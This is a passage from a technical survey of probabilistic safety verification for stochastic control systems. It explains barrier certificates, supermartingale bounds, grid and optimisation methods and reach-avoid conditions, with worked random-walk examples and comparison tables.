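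Vinod and Oishi also compared their method, which is part of the MATLAB toolbox SReachTools, with StocHy, a tool that builds interval models. They used a linear system with no control input. In two dimensions, their polytope was larger than StocHy's set except when StocHy used its finest grid. In three or more dimensions, StocHy returned only trivial bounds on the grids they tried. The test suited the convex method, because its restriction to commands fixed in advance has no effect on a system without control input. StocHy also accepts general stochastic hybrid systems. The comparison dates from 2018 and does not cover later versions of either tool.

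### Widening a noise-free reachable set

*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) separates the effect of the inputs from the effect of the noise in nonlinear continuous-time systems. The method first computes a set that contains every state the system could reach without noise, then widens it by a ball whose radius is large enough to cover the effect of the noise with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires bounds on the strength of the noise and on how quickly neighbouring noise-free paths separate. Engineers can compute the noise-free set with existing software for deterministic systems.

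If the widened set does not touch the unsafe set, the system is safe at that moment with probability at least 1 − δ, though it may have been unsafe earlier. Boole's inequality extends the guarantee to a finite list of times, but not to the times between them. This requires only a slightly larger radius, because the radius depends on δ only through the square root of log(1/δ). Splitting a failure probability of 0.01 over ten times means using δ = 0.001 at each, which enlarges the radius by roughly a fifth. With earlier bounds, which depend on the square root of 1/δ, the radius would more than triple.

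### Linear and semidefinite programs

Schmid and Lygeros's linear program replaces the equalities in the recursion with inequalities. Let W_k(x) stand for the best achievable safety probability from step k onwards. The program sets W_H to 1 on the safe set and 0 elsewhere, and requires

W_k(x) ≥ E( W_{k+1}(x[k+1]) given x[k] = x and u[k] = a )

for every safe state x and every action a, with W_k equal to 0 on the unsafe set. It then makes W as small as possible on average over the safe set. By backward induction, every function that satisfies the inequalities is at least as large as the best safety probability. The smallest one equals it, except perhaps on a negligible set of states.

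To obtain a finite program, the analyst restricts W to a family such as weighted sums of bell-shaped functions and solves for the weights. This still leaves infinitely many constraints, which Schmid and Lygeros check only at randomly sampled states and actions in their robot example, so the result may violate the inequalities between the samples. Their method generally gave higher probabilities of success than the grid did.

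Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization*, enforce the constraints everywhere. They assume the next state has a Gaussian distribution, or a mixture of Gaussians, whose mean is a linear function of the state and action plus a constant. The expected value of a Gaussian bump is then another Gaussian bump, so the right-hand side of each inequality has an exact formula. To show that one bump lies above another, they take logarithms, which turns the comparison into a quadratic inequality. If quadratic inequalities also describe the safe set, the target and the actions, a semidefinite program (a convex optimisation over matrices) can enforce the constraint at every point.

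The result is an upper bound on the probability of success, so it serves as a benchmark, not a guarantee. If no policy can succeed with probability above 0.90 and the current one achieves 0.88, there is little reason to search for a better one. On five small problems, however, the bound of Kariotoglou and colleagues exceeded the grid's estimate of the optimum by 0.05 to 0.47 on average, which is often too loose to show whether a search is worthwhile. The policies they derived from the bounds were more useful. In simulation, these policies succeeded more often than the grid's on three of the five problems and less often on the other two, and the success rates differed by less than 0.09.

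Schmid and Lygeros also give a program that does provide a guarantee. It reverses the inequalities, so that W lies below the safety probability of every policy, and maximizes W. If the controller is already fixed, the constraints need to hold only for the actions it takes, and W is then a lower bound on its safety probability.

### When the only randomness is in the parameters

Some systems are random only at the start. A component may have an unknown friction coefficient, for example, but behave deterministically once it has left the factory. *ProbReach* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) presents a tool for hybrid systems of this kind. The user supplies the differential equations, the rules for switching between modes, the distribution of the random parameters and a maximum number of switches. The tool returns an interval, as narrow as the user asks, that is certain to contain the failure probability.

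In one example, a room starts at a temperature drawn from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 1. It cools to 18 degrees, then a heater comes on. The event of interest is that, after 0.6 units of time, the heater is on and the temperature is between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees. This model is simple enough to solve by hand. The event occurs if the starting temperature is between about 27.06 and 27.61, which has a probability of about 0.0067.

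ProbReach finds such ranges without a formula. It cuts off the extreme tails of the parameter's distribution, accounts for their probability in the final error, and divides the rest into small intervals. For each interval, a solver called dReach checks whether any value leads to failure and whether any value avoids it.

- If no value leads to failure, ProbReach subtracts the interval's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1.
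- If no value avoids failure, it adds the interval's probability to the lower bound, which starts at 0.
- If neither answer is a definite no, it splits the interval in half and tries again.

No algorithm can answer such questions exactly for all hybrid systems, so dReach loosens the conditions by a small margin δ. A "no" is then always correct, but a "yes" may be a false alarm. ProbReach changes its bounds only after a "no", so a false alarm slows the computation but never makes the result wrong.

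This approach is particularly useful for rare failures. For a version of the thermostat with a failure probability of about one in ten million, ProbReach computed an interval about 10⁻⁹ wide. Shmarov and Zuliani calculate that random simulation would need 2.3 × 10¹⁹ runs to achieve the same width, but they use a general formula that doesn't account for how rare the event is. A standard normal approximation gives a figure closer to 10¹³, which is still far too many to run.

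The method is much less suited to noise that arrives at every step. To analyse the random walk, the user would have to treat each of the ten steps as a separate random parameter. ProbReach would then have to divide a ten-dimensional space into small boxes, even though the system's state is a single number.

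## How a barrier certificate bounds the failure probability

A barrier certificate requires only one function B of the state and one inequality that limits how much B can grow, on average, in a single step. The grid recursion, by comparison, stores a number for every cell and updates all of them at every step. We assume a fixed policy, so the expected value of B at the next state, written E[B(next) | x], depends only on the present state x. If the policy changes with time, the inequality has to hold at every step for the action the policy gives at that step.

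### A function that does not grow on average

For an infinite horizon, a certificate has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- E[B(next) | x] ≤ B(x) at every safe state.

The probability that the system ever fails, starting from x_0, is then at most B(x_0).

The third condition does not apply at unsafe states, so B might grow without limit after a failure. To get round this, stop the system for good at the first unsafe state it enters, which doesn't change whether it has failed. Let M[k] be the value of B at the state of the stopped system at step k. Before a failure, M does not rise on average, because of the third condition. After a failure, it stays constant. M is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, and its expected value at any step n is at most B(x_0). If the system has failed by step n, M[n] is at least 1, and otherwise it is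 at least 0. Hence

P(failure by step n) ≤ E(M[n]) ≤ B(x_0).

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so it also bounds the probability of ever failing.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at M[0] ever reaches a level c is at most M[0]/c. The proof is the same, except that the process stops when it first reaches c. A roulette player who starts with 10 pounds and cannot borrow therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding 100 pounds, whatever the betting system. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for the player's wealth at one fixed time, and stopping the process extends the bound to all times.

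Wisniewski and Bujorianu, in *Safety of Stochastic Systems*, bound the failure probability above by the highest value of B on the initial set divided by its lowest value on the unsafe set. Setting the lowest unsafe value to 1 is only a convenient choice of scale. If the starting state is random, the average of B over the starting states can replace the highest value.

A test system used by Chen and colleagues shows the infinite-horizon bound at work. The state is a single number with

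x[k+1] = (w[k] − 0.5) x[k],

where w[k] is uniform between −1 and 1. The safe set is [−1, 1] and the system starts at −0.9. Since the noise multiplies the state, it dies away as the state approaches zero. Take B to be the fifth power of |x|. The multiplier w − 0.5 is uniform between −1.5 and 0.5, and the average of the fifth power of its absolute value is 0.95, so B shrinks by 5 per cent per step on average. The system therefore leaves the safe set with probability at most 0.9 to the power 5, which is 0.59, however long it runs. Chen and colleagues computed the failure probability over 50 steps as 0.2321. The simpler choice B = x² is also valid, but it proves only 0.81. The sixth power would give a lower value at the start, but it grows by 22 per cent per step on average and so fails the third condition.

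### Why unbounded noise defeats the infinite-horizon bound

The random walk between two walls is certain to fail eventually, so any valid B must be at least 1 at every starting state, and the bound is useless.

The three conditions lead directly to the same conclusion. Suppose the lowest value of B on the safe set is m < 1, and the walk is at a state where B equals m. The next value of B cannot be less than m, and with positive probability the walk jumps out of the interval, where B is at least 1. The average next value is therefore greater than m, which violates the third condition. The argument works for any system with a bounded safe set and additive Gaussian noise, because the noise can carry the system out of the safe set from anywhere inside it.

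*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) cites Kushner for the claim that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. The constant function B = 1 is a counterexample, but it only proves that the failure probability is at most 1.

### Allowing a fixed rise per step

Over a finite horizon, B can be allowed to grow a little. Replace the third condition with

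E[B(next) | x] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state,

where β is a nonnegative constant. The expected value of M now rises by at most β per step, so after H steps it is at most B(x_0) + βH. By the same argument as before,

failure probability ≤ B(x_0) + βH.

Replacing B(x_0) with the highest value of B on X_0 gives a guarantee that covers the whole initial set. In *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2012), Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake used the relaxation with the constant β for continuous-time systems and called the resulting processes c-martingales, with c in place of β.

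The finite-horizon bound is the infinite-horizon bound applied to a system whose state includes time, a reduction that Wisniewski and Bujorianu also use. The quantity B(x) + β(H − k) is the current value of B plus the maximum expected growth allowed over the remaining H − k steps. At each step, B increases by at most β in expectation and the second term decreases by exactly β, so the sum is a supermartingale.

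For the random walk, B = x² is a barrier certificate. It is nonnegative and is at least 1 outside [−1, 1]. Its expected value rises by 0.01 per step, so β = 0.01. On the initial set, B is at most 0.25² = 0.0625. Over ten steps, the failure probability is therefore at most 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625, and the safety probability is at least 0.8375.

This number is also the expected square of the walk's position after ten steps if nothing stops it. Dividing it by the squared distance to the wall, which is 1, gives the Chebyshev bound on the probability of being outside at step 10. The certificate proves that the same number also bounds the probability of getting outside at any time in the first ten steps. The bound is about fourteen times the true failure probability of 0.0116, partly because x² adds 0.0625 to it for a walk that starts at 0.25, even though such a walk is unlikely to reach the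 wall soon.

A good certificate B has to start rising well before the edge of the safe set, so that no single step brings a large expected rise. Laurenti and Lahijanian show why it fails to set B to 1 on the unsafe set and 0 everywhere else. B is then zero at the starting state, but the constant β has to cover the largest expected rise anywhere in the safe set. A walk at the edge of the interval leaves it on the next step with probability 0.5, so β is 0.5. Over ten steps the bound is 5, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1.

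### Letting the growth depend on the state

A fixed allowance β is the same at the centre of the interval as at the wall. A more flexible condition makes it depend on B:

E[B(next) | x] ≤ B(x)/α + β at every safe state,

where α is a positive constant. If α is above 1, B has to shrink by a fixed proportion before β is added, as it may in a system whose controller pulls it back towards the centre. If α is 1, this is the c-martingale condition. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, took the condition for α of at least 1 from Kushner's work on stability. The bound it gives is

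failure probability ≤ α^(−H) B(x_0) + β (1 + α^(−1) + ... + α^(−(H−1))),

valid when αβ − α + 1 ≥ 0.

Chen and colleagues prove this from the backward recursion for V_k. Let b_j(x) be the proposed bound when j steps remain. With no steps left, b_0 = B, which is at least as large as the indicator of the unsafe set. For every further step, the formula amounts to dividing by α and adding β:

b_{j+1}(x) = b_j(x)/α + β.

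We have to check that if b_j is at least the failure probability with j steps left, then b_{j+1} is at least the failure probability with j + 1 steps left.

From a safe state x, the probability of failing within j+1 steps is the average, over the next state, of the probability of failing within j steps. This is at most the average of b_j at the next state. Since b_j is α^(−j) times B plus a constant, the condition on E[B(next) | x] bounds that average by α^(−j)(B(x)/α + β) plus the same constant, which is b_{j+1}(x).

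At an unsafe state, the failure probability is 1, so b_{j+1} must be at least 1 there. Since b_j ≥ 1, we have b_{j+1} ≥ 1/α + β. This lower bound is at least 1 exactly when αβ − α + 1 ≥ 0, which is why the extra requirement is needed.

Ignoring the requirement can give a false guarantee. Consider a machine that breaks with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers. Let B be 0 while it works and 1 once it has broken. From the working state, E[B(next) | x] is 0.01, so the condition holds there with β = 0.01 and any α. With α = 2, the formula gives a bound of about 0.02 over ten steps, but the true failure probability is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096. The bound is too low because the formula includes a halving of B at every step, even after a failure, when B actually stays at 1.

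When the requirement fails and β is between 0 and 1, there is a simple repair. In that case 1/α is less than 1 − β, so we can replace 1/α with the larger number 1 − β. The condition becomes weaker and therefore still holds, and the requirement is now met exactly. The bound becomes

failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − B(x_0)) (1 − β)^H.

For the machine, this gives 0.096, which is the exact answer.

Chen and colleagues also replace the requirement with a weaker one. For a given unsafe state, the numbers b_0, b_1, up to b_H either only increase or only decrease, so it is enough that b_0 and b_H are at least 1 on the unsafe set. The definition of B already requires this of b_0. The condition on b_H can hold even if αβ − α + 1 is negative, provided B is well above 1 at the unsafe states. In their experiments, the weaker requirement tightened the bounds for the system with multiplicative noise when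 α was at least 1, but made no difference for a random walk with a 20-step horizon.

### Growth in proportion to B

*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* extends the condition to values of α below 1. B may then grow by a fixed percentage per step, so the permitted increase is large where B is high and very small where B is low. This suits the random walk, because a walk near the centre needs several steps to reach the unsafe set.

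The function to try is the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(z), the average of e^z and e^(−z). It is 1 at zero and grows exponentially in both directions. Take

B(x) = cosh(7.6x)/cosh(7.6).

This function equals 1 at both walls and exceeds 1 beyond them. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 multiplies the expected value of cosh(cx) by exp(0.005c²) for every x. For c = 7.6 the exponent is 0.2888, so the expected value grows by about 33 per cent per step. The condition therefore holds as an equality with β = 0 and α = exp(−0.2888). With β = 0, the requirement αβ − α + 1 ≥ 0 reduces to α ≤ 1, which holds.

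At the ends of the initial set, B is cosh(1.9)/cosh(7.6), or 0.00342. Ten steps of growth multiply this by exp(2.888), or about 18, so the failure probability is at most 0.0614 and the safety probability is at least 0.9386. At the centre of the interval, B starts at 0.001 and rises on average by only 0.0003 in one step, compared with 0.01 for x². At the wall, B rises by about 0.33. With x², a rise that large would require a huge β.

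The choice c = 7.6 is a compromise, because a larger c lowers the starting value of B but makes B grow faster. With c = 5 the failure bound is 0.089, and with c = 10 it is 0.083. A good first guess for c is the distance from the start to the nearer wall divided by the total variance of the noise, here 0.75/0.1 = 7.5.

The theorem also allows β to be negative and gives a separate formula for αβ − α + 1 < 0. When α is at most 1, however, that formula never gives a bound below 1, so it is uninformative. Suppose B has a minimum m < 1 on the safe set. From the state where B equals m, the average next value is at least m, so m ≤ m/α + β. But αβ − α + 1 < 0 means that β < 1 − 1/α, and the two inequalities together contradict m < 1. B is therefore at least 1 everywhere, so the bound is too.

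### What happens as the horizon grows

With B = x², the bound is 0.0625 + 0.01H, which exceeds 1 from step 94 onward and then gives no information. At step 94, the walk still has a probability of roughly 0.4 of being inside the interval. This estimate relies on the survival probability shrinking by a nearly constant factor, about 0.989, at each step after the first few dozen. The factor is the largest eigenvalue of the operation that averages a function over one step and sets it to zero outside the walls.

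| Steps | Failure bound from x² | Failure bound from cosh, with the best c | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1625 | 0.0614 | 0.0116 |
| 50 | 0.5625 | 0.795 | about 0.32 (estimate) |
| 94 | 1 (no information) | 1 (no information) | about 0.6 (estimate) |

The best c depends heavily on the horizon. The certificate with c = 7.6 works well for ten steps but gives no information from step 20 onwards. At 50 steps, the best c is about 1.65, but x² does better than any of these cosh functions. An analyst who wants guarantees for several horizons may therefore need a different certificate for each.

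### Continuous time

When the state moves continuously, the expected change in one step becomes an expected rate of change. The infinitesimal generator, written A, gives this rate. For a function B of the state,

AB(x) = limit, as t tends to 0, of (E[B(x(t)) | x(0) = x] − B(x))/t.

For the one-dimensional system dx = f(x) dt + s(x) dW, where the fixed policy is already part of f, the generator is

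AB = f dB/dx + ½ s² d²B/dx².

These are the same drift and noise terms as in the differential equation for the exact failure probability.

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas proved the infinite-horizon theorem in this setting. If B is twice differentiable, nonnegative and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and AB ≤ 0, then the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most B(x_0). If there is no drift and the noise never vanishes, AB ≤ 0 means that B is concave between the two walls. Since B is at least 1 at both walls, it is also at least 1 everywhere between them.

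For a finite horizon T, the condition AB ≤ β gives the bound B(x_0) + βT. The more general condition is

AB(x) ≤ −λB(x) + β at every safe state,

where λ is the rate at which B would decay without the β term. If β ≥ λ > 0, integrating this inequality over time gives

failure probability ≤ e^(−λT) B(x_0) + (β/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)).

Santoyo and colleagues give a looser bound that replaces λ with β in the exponentials. If β is smaller than λ, this bound is 1 − (1 − B(x_0))e^(−βT), which corresponds to the formula for the breaking machine.

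Both hand calculations for the random walk also work in continuous time. If the walk has variance 0.01 per unit of time, AB is 0.005 times the second derivative of B, so AB is 0.01 for x² and 0.2888B for the cosh function. The cosh function therefore has a negative λ and β = 0, and integration gives a bound of e^(0.2888T) B(x_0). After ten units of time, the failure bounds are again 0.1625 and 0.0614. These bounds also cover crossings between steps, so the true probability to compare them with is that of the continuous walk, about 0.018.

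In their continuous-time theorems, Santoyo and colleagues define B on a bounded state space that contains the unsafe set, and they stop the process when it leaves that space. A drone that leaves the space without first reaching the unsafe set therefore counts as safe. If leaving is dangerous, the boundary of the space has to be part of the unsafe set.

The generator also exists for many processes that jump or switch between modes. Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove the barrier bound for a broad class of Markov processes, including systems that follow deterministic paths between random jumps and diffusions that switch at random between several sets of equations. The argument about stopping at the first failure stays the same, as long as the analyst uses the right generator for the process.

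### Moving obstacles

So far the unsafe set has been fixed, but it can also move, as when a drone shares its airspace with other aircraft. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) studies obstacles that follow a known rule of motion from a known starting position.

One approach is to add the obstacles' positions to the state. A collision then depends only on the enlarged state, not on time, so the unsafe set is fixed again and the ordinary theorem applies. This also works if the obstacles move at random. However, every obstacle adds dimensions, which makes B harder to find.

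The other approach uses a separate function B_k for each step k. Let X_u(k) be the unsafe set at step k, including the obstacles where they are at that moment. The conditions are:

- B_k(x) ≥ 0 at every state, for every k from 0 to H.
- B_k(x) ≥ 1 at every state in X_u(k).
- E[B_{k+1}(next) | x] ≤ B_k(x) + β_k at every state that is safe at step k, for every k from 0 to H − 1.

The failure probability is then at most the highest value of B_0 on the initial set plus the sum of all the β_k. The proof again uses backward induction from step H. At each step, B_k plus the remaining allowances is at least the true failure probability.

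Mazouz and colleagues number their functions by the steps remaining but use the same index for the obstacles' positions, which would run the obstacles' motion backwards if implemented literally. The conditions above index both the functions and the positions by the time step.

The bounds with α and β are a special case of this scheme, because the functions b_j, taken in order of time, form a sequence of certificates with every β_k equal to zero. The functions b_j all have the same shape and differ only in scale and an added constant. Using a separate function for each step also allows the shape to change as the obstacles move.

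Rescaling a barrier function over time can be enough to handle a moving obstacle. Suppose obstacles narrow the random walk's safe interval to [−0.8, 0.8] at steps 0 to 4 and then move away, leaving [−1, 1] from step 5 onwards. A single fixed unsafe set would have to include everything beyond ±0.8 at all times, and the best cosh certificate would then give a failure bound of about 0.234. With a time-varying certificate, let B_k be the earlier cosh function multiplied by exp(0.2888(10 − k)). These functions satisfy the third condition with β_k = 0. The value at 0.8 is about 1.24 at step 4 and higher at earlier steps, so the functions exceed 1 everywhere outside the narrower interval while the obstacles are there. The failure bound is still 0.0614, because the obstacles are close only while the walk has had little time to reach them.

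Mazouz and colleagues compared the two approaches on several systems, using polynomials for B. The table gives their highest lower bounds on the probability of staying safe for ten steps, with the computing time in brackets.

| System | One function, obstacles added to the state | One function per step |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable one-dimensional system, one obstacle | 0.54 (199 s) | 0.89 (0.4 s) |
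| Van der Pol oscillator, one obstacle | 0.22 (900 s) | 0.81 (28 s) |
| Van der Pol oscillator, two obstacles | 0.13 (912 s) | 0.73 (841 s) |
| Four-dimensional quadrotor, one obstacle | 0.21 (912 s) | 0.95 (743 s) |

The Van der Pol oscillator is a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables. In all four cases, separate functions gave a much better guarantee in less time, although they were only slightly faster on the two largest problems. They needed only low-degree polynomials, whereas the single function had a degree of up to 24.

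The bounds can be loose. For the oscillator with one obstacle, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe was 0.65 over five steps and 0.81 over ten. A system that stays safe for ten steps is also safe for the first five, so the true five-step probability must be at least 0.81. The five-step calculation used polynomials of degree 2 and the ten-step one used degree 4, which suggests that the lower degree was too restrictive.

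## How tight the bounds are and when a certificate must exist

A sound certificate can still give a bound many times the true failure probability, as x² does for the random walk. Laurenti and Lahijanian identify where this gap arises by treating a certificate as an approximation to the backward recursion for V_k.

### Where a certificate loses accuracy

The recursion can start from B instead of the indicator of the unsafe set, so that U_H(x) = B(x) at step H. At each earlier step, the value at an unsafe state is still B(x), and the value at a safe state is the average of the next step's values, as in the exact recursion. Because B is at least as large as the indicator everywhere and the recursion is monotone, U_k ≥ V_k at every step.

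Computing U_k is as hard as computing V_k, but the constant β makes it unnecessary. Each step back adds at most β, so

V_0(x) ≤ U_0(x) ≤ B(x) + βH.

The first inequality is loose if B is positive at safe states or above 1 at unsafe ones. The second is loose because a single β has to bound the expected rise everywhere in the safe set, including at states the system rarely visits.

The random walk from 0.25 shows both effects. When B is the indicator, U_0 equals the true failure probability, so all the excess comes from β. When B = x², the expected rise is 0.01 at every state, so a constant β raises the bound only slightly, from U_0 ≈ 0.1623 to 0.1625, and nearly all the excess comes from the shape of B.

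### The comparison on the random walk

Laurenti and Lahijanian computed lower bounds on the random walk's safety probability using several kinds of certificate and two grids. The table also includes three certificates worked out by hand.

| Method | Lower bound on safety probability | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator of the unsafe set | 0 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0.001 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |
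| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.8275 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 0.8379 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |
| Polynomial, degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |
| Neural network, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | 0.802 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |
| x² | 0.8375 | By hand |
| Piecewise quadratic | 0.8491 | By hand |
| Hyperbolic cosine, proportional growth | 0.9386 | By hand |
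| Grid, cell width 0.1 | 0.751 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |
| Grid, cell width 0.02 | 0.975 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |
| True value | 0.9884 | Laurenti and Lahijanian |

The solver returned 0.001 for degree 2, although the quadratic x² gives a bound of 0.8375. It also fell short at degree 4, returning 0.8275, when the optimum must be at least 0.8375 because polynomials of degree up to 4 include x². The neural network's result likewise depends on how well the training and checking worked, as well as on the barrier condition.

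A simple function with a flat middle gives a better bound than the polynomials, whose bound stays at 0.8386 from degree 12 to degree 16. Let B be zero for |x| ≤ a and ((|x| − a)/(1 − a))² beyond that. It equals 1 at the walls, and its expected value rises by at most 0.01/(1 − a)² per step. The best choice is a = 0.117, which gives B(0.25) = 0.0228 and β = 0.0128. The failure bound over ten steps is then 0.1509, so the walk stays safe with probability at least 0.8491. The flat middle helps because it lowers B at the starting point, 0.25, which is not in itself dangerous.

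### How good an additive certificate can be

All the certificates that Laurenti and Lahijanian tested are additive, meaning they allow the same expected rise β at every state. No additive certificate can give a bound close to the true probability on this example.

An additive certificate bounds the failure probability even when the number of steps is not fixed in advance. If the walk starts at 0.25, an observer watching it may stop it at any time, provided that the average run lasts at most ten steps. The expected value of B rises by at most β per step until the observer stops the walk, so the probability of failure is at most B(0.25) + 10β for every such stopping rule.

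Some of these rules give a much higher failure probability than stopping after a fixed ten steps. One stops the walk once it falls below about 0.19 and otherwise lets it run until it leaves the interval. Most runs then end quickly, so a few can be long while the average stays at about ten steps. Roughly 13 per cent of runs fail (an estimate that corrects for how far the walk overshoots each boundary). Every additive certificate must allow for that 13 per cent, so none can prove a safety probability above about 0.87.

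Certificates with proportional growth can prove a higher safety probability. If E[B(next) | x] ≤ λB(x) at every safe state, with λ above 1, then B(x_0) is at least the expected value of λ^(−T), where T is the step at which the walk first leaves the interval. This expected value is itself a valid certificate, so it is the best one for that λ. With the best λ, the failure bound is about 0.04, so these certificates can prove a safety probability of at most about 0.96.

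Using a separate function for each step removes the ceiling. The functions V_0 to V_H satisfy the conditions for such a sequence with every β_k equal to zero, and they give a bound of exactly 0.9884.

Additive certificates with a single function, unlike grids, have no guarantee of converging to the true safety probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that this is true of certificates generally, but it does not extend that far. Their comparison of computation is fairer to certificates. The finer grid requires 1,000 small linear programs, one for each of 100 cells at each of ten steps, while a certificate requires one optimisation. With the same spacing in three dimensions, the grid would have a million cells.

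### Conditions that tighten the bound

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement on unsafe states, but it improves the best available bound very little. On their system with multiplicative noise, where the true failure probability over 50 steps is 0.2321, the older condition gives at best 0.5903 and theirs 0.5891. Its practical benefit is that the analyst no longer has to choose α so carefully. At α = 1.01, the older condition gives 0.7428 and the new one 0.5915.

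For a random walk with the same noise and walls, starting within 0.1 of the centre and running for 20 steps, allowing proportional growth tightens the bound. With polynomials of degree 4, the bound falls from 0.21 at α = 1 to 0.19 at α = 0.96, but rises to 0.249 at α = 0.9. A hand calculation with the simple hyperbolic cosine family gives 0.184 at c = 4.8, close to the solver's result. The true probability is estimated at about 0.04, so even the best of these bounds is more than four times that.

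Another relaxation lets B rise on average in a single step if it falls over several. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2022), in *K-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, require that the expected value of B after k steps be no higher than its present value, and separately limit the expected rise in one step to a constant c. Along steps 0, k, 2k and so on, B is then a supermartingale, so the probability of being unsafe at any of these steps is at most B(x_0). Along steps 1, k+1, 2k+1 and so on, the expected value starts at no more than B(x_0) + c. Adding up the k bounds gives

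probability of ever failing ≤ kB(x_0) + ck(k − 1)/2.

These conditions have to hold at unsafe states too, because the argument follows the process through the steps in between.

Consider a system with two coordinates, p and q, in which the next p is 2vq and the next q is vp/4, where v is noise with mean zero and variance one. The safe set is the unit disc, and the system starts at p = q = 0.1. The function p² + q² is not an ordinary certificate, because its expected value can quadruple in one step. Over two steps, however, its expected value falls to a quarter of its starting value. It starts at 0.02 and its expected value after one step is 0.0406, so the probability of ever leaving the disc is at most the sum, 0.0606. The function p² + 4q² is an ordinary certificate and gives a better bound, 0.05. The two-step condition is useful when the search covers only simple functions and misses ones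 like p² + 4q².

### Every safety probability has a certificate

For an infinite horizon, let V(x) be the probability of ever failing from x. V satisfies a Bellman equation, which has the same form as the recursion: V(x) = 1 at unsafe states, and V(x) = E[V(next) | x] at safe ones. Replacing each equality with "at least" and requiring the function to be nonnegative gives the three conditions for an infinite-horizon barrier certificate.

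Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proves that a certificate satisfying these conditions with B(x_0) ≤ p exists if and only if the probability of ever failing from x_0 is at most p. The "only if" part is the ordinary barrier theorem. The "if" part holds because V itself is such a certificate. A result showing that a certificate exists whenever the claim is true is called a converse theorem.

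The Bellman equation can have solutions other than V. For instance, if the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever, the constant function 1 is another solution. Any nonnegative solution can still be used for safety verification, because it is at least as large as V and so gives a valid, if weaker, bound.

The theorem implies that any gap between the certified bound and the true failure probability over an infinite horizon comes from the family of functions searched or from the search itself, not from the certificate conditions. It also implies that k-inductive certificates cannot prove a lower failure probability than ordinary ones, although they may prove the same bound with simpler functions.

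But the certificate that the theorem provides is V itself, the function the analyst was trying to avoid computing. V may also be hard to approximate with a polynomial. In the system with multiplicative noise, a state at the wall leaves the safe set on the next step with probability 0.25 and lands within 0.5 of the centre with probability 0.5. V is therefore well below 1 at the wall and jumps to 1 just beyond it. A polynomial is continuous, and one of low degree has to start rising far inside the safe set, which helps to explain why the bounds for this system stay near 0.59.

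### Certificates for reaching a target

A reach-avoid certificate must bound the probability of success from below. Let L be a function that is at most 1 on the target G, at most 0 on the unsafe set and bounded on the safe set. The natural condition at the remaining states is L(x) ≤ E[L(next) | x], and we would like this to imply that the system reaches G with probability at least L(x_0).

This conclusion can be false. Suppose a drone hovers forever away from the landing pad, and let L be 1 on the safe set and 0 elsewhere. All the conditions hold, and they would imply that the drone lands with probability one. Here it does matter that the Bellman equation has several solutions, because some of them lie above the true probability.

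Researchers have found several ways to exclude this case.

| Condition at safe states outside the target | Further assumption | Success probabilities it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| L ≤ E[L(next)] | The system leaves these states with probability one | Up to and including the true value |
| L ≤ γE[L(next)], for some γ between 0 and 1 | None | Any value below the true one |
| L ≤ E[L(next)] and L ≤ E[w(next)] − w, for a bounded function w | None | Any value below the true one |

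Xue proves that all three conditions are necessary for a single starting state. The assumption in the first row holds, for example, if the safe set is bounded and the noise is additive and Gaussian. For the hovering drone, the second condition requires L ≤ γL and the third requires L ≤ 0, so neither allows L to be positive.

The factor γ discounts late arrivals, so a run that reaches the target at step T counts as only γ^T of a success. For a target about 100 steps away, γ = 0.99 reduces the provable probability to roughly a third of the true one, while γ = 0.9999 reduces it by only 1 per cent. In the third row, the expected value of w must rise by at least L at each step. Since w is bounded, the system cannot spend unlimited time where L is well above zero.

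For nonnegative L, the two-function condition is at least as permissive as the discounted one, because if L satisfies the discounted condition, setting w = γL/(1 − γ) satisfies the two-function condition. If L is a polynomial, w is a polynomial of the same degree. With the two-function condition, the analyst doesn't have to choose γ but has to search for two functions.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a different-looking condition called a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove a success probability p, they look for a nonnegative function Q that is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. Outside the target, wherever Q is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value must fall by at least a fixed ε.

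Apart from a small margin, this is equivalent to the discounted condition. Given Q, the function L = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)Q) satisfies the discounted condition with γ = 1 − (1 − p)ε. Conversely, if L is at least p + s on the initial set for some small positive s, then Q = (1 − L + s)/(1 − p) is a reach-avoid supermartingale. Xue's main objection to the method is that Žikelić and colleagues assume the system never leaves some closed and bounded set, and many systems have no such set.

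### When a continuous or polynomial certificate exists

An existence theorem for arbitrary functions is of limited use to someone searching over polynomials or neural networks, which are continuous. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, proves that a polynomial certificate exists for infinite-horizon reach-avoid problems under these assumptions:

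- The dynamics are continuous in the state.
- The safe set and the target are open and bounded, and the initial set is closed and bounded.
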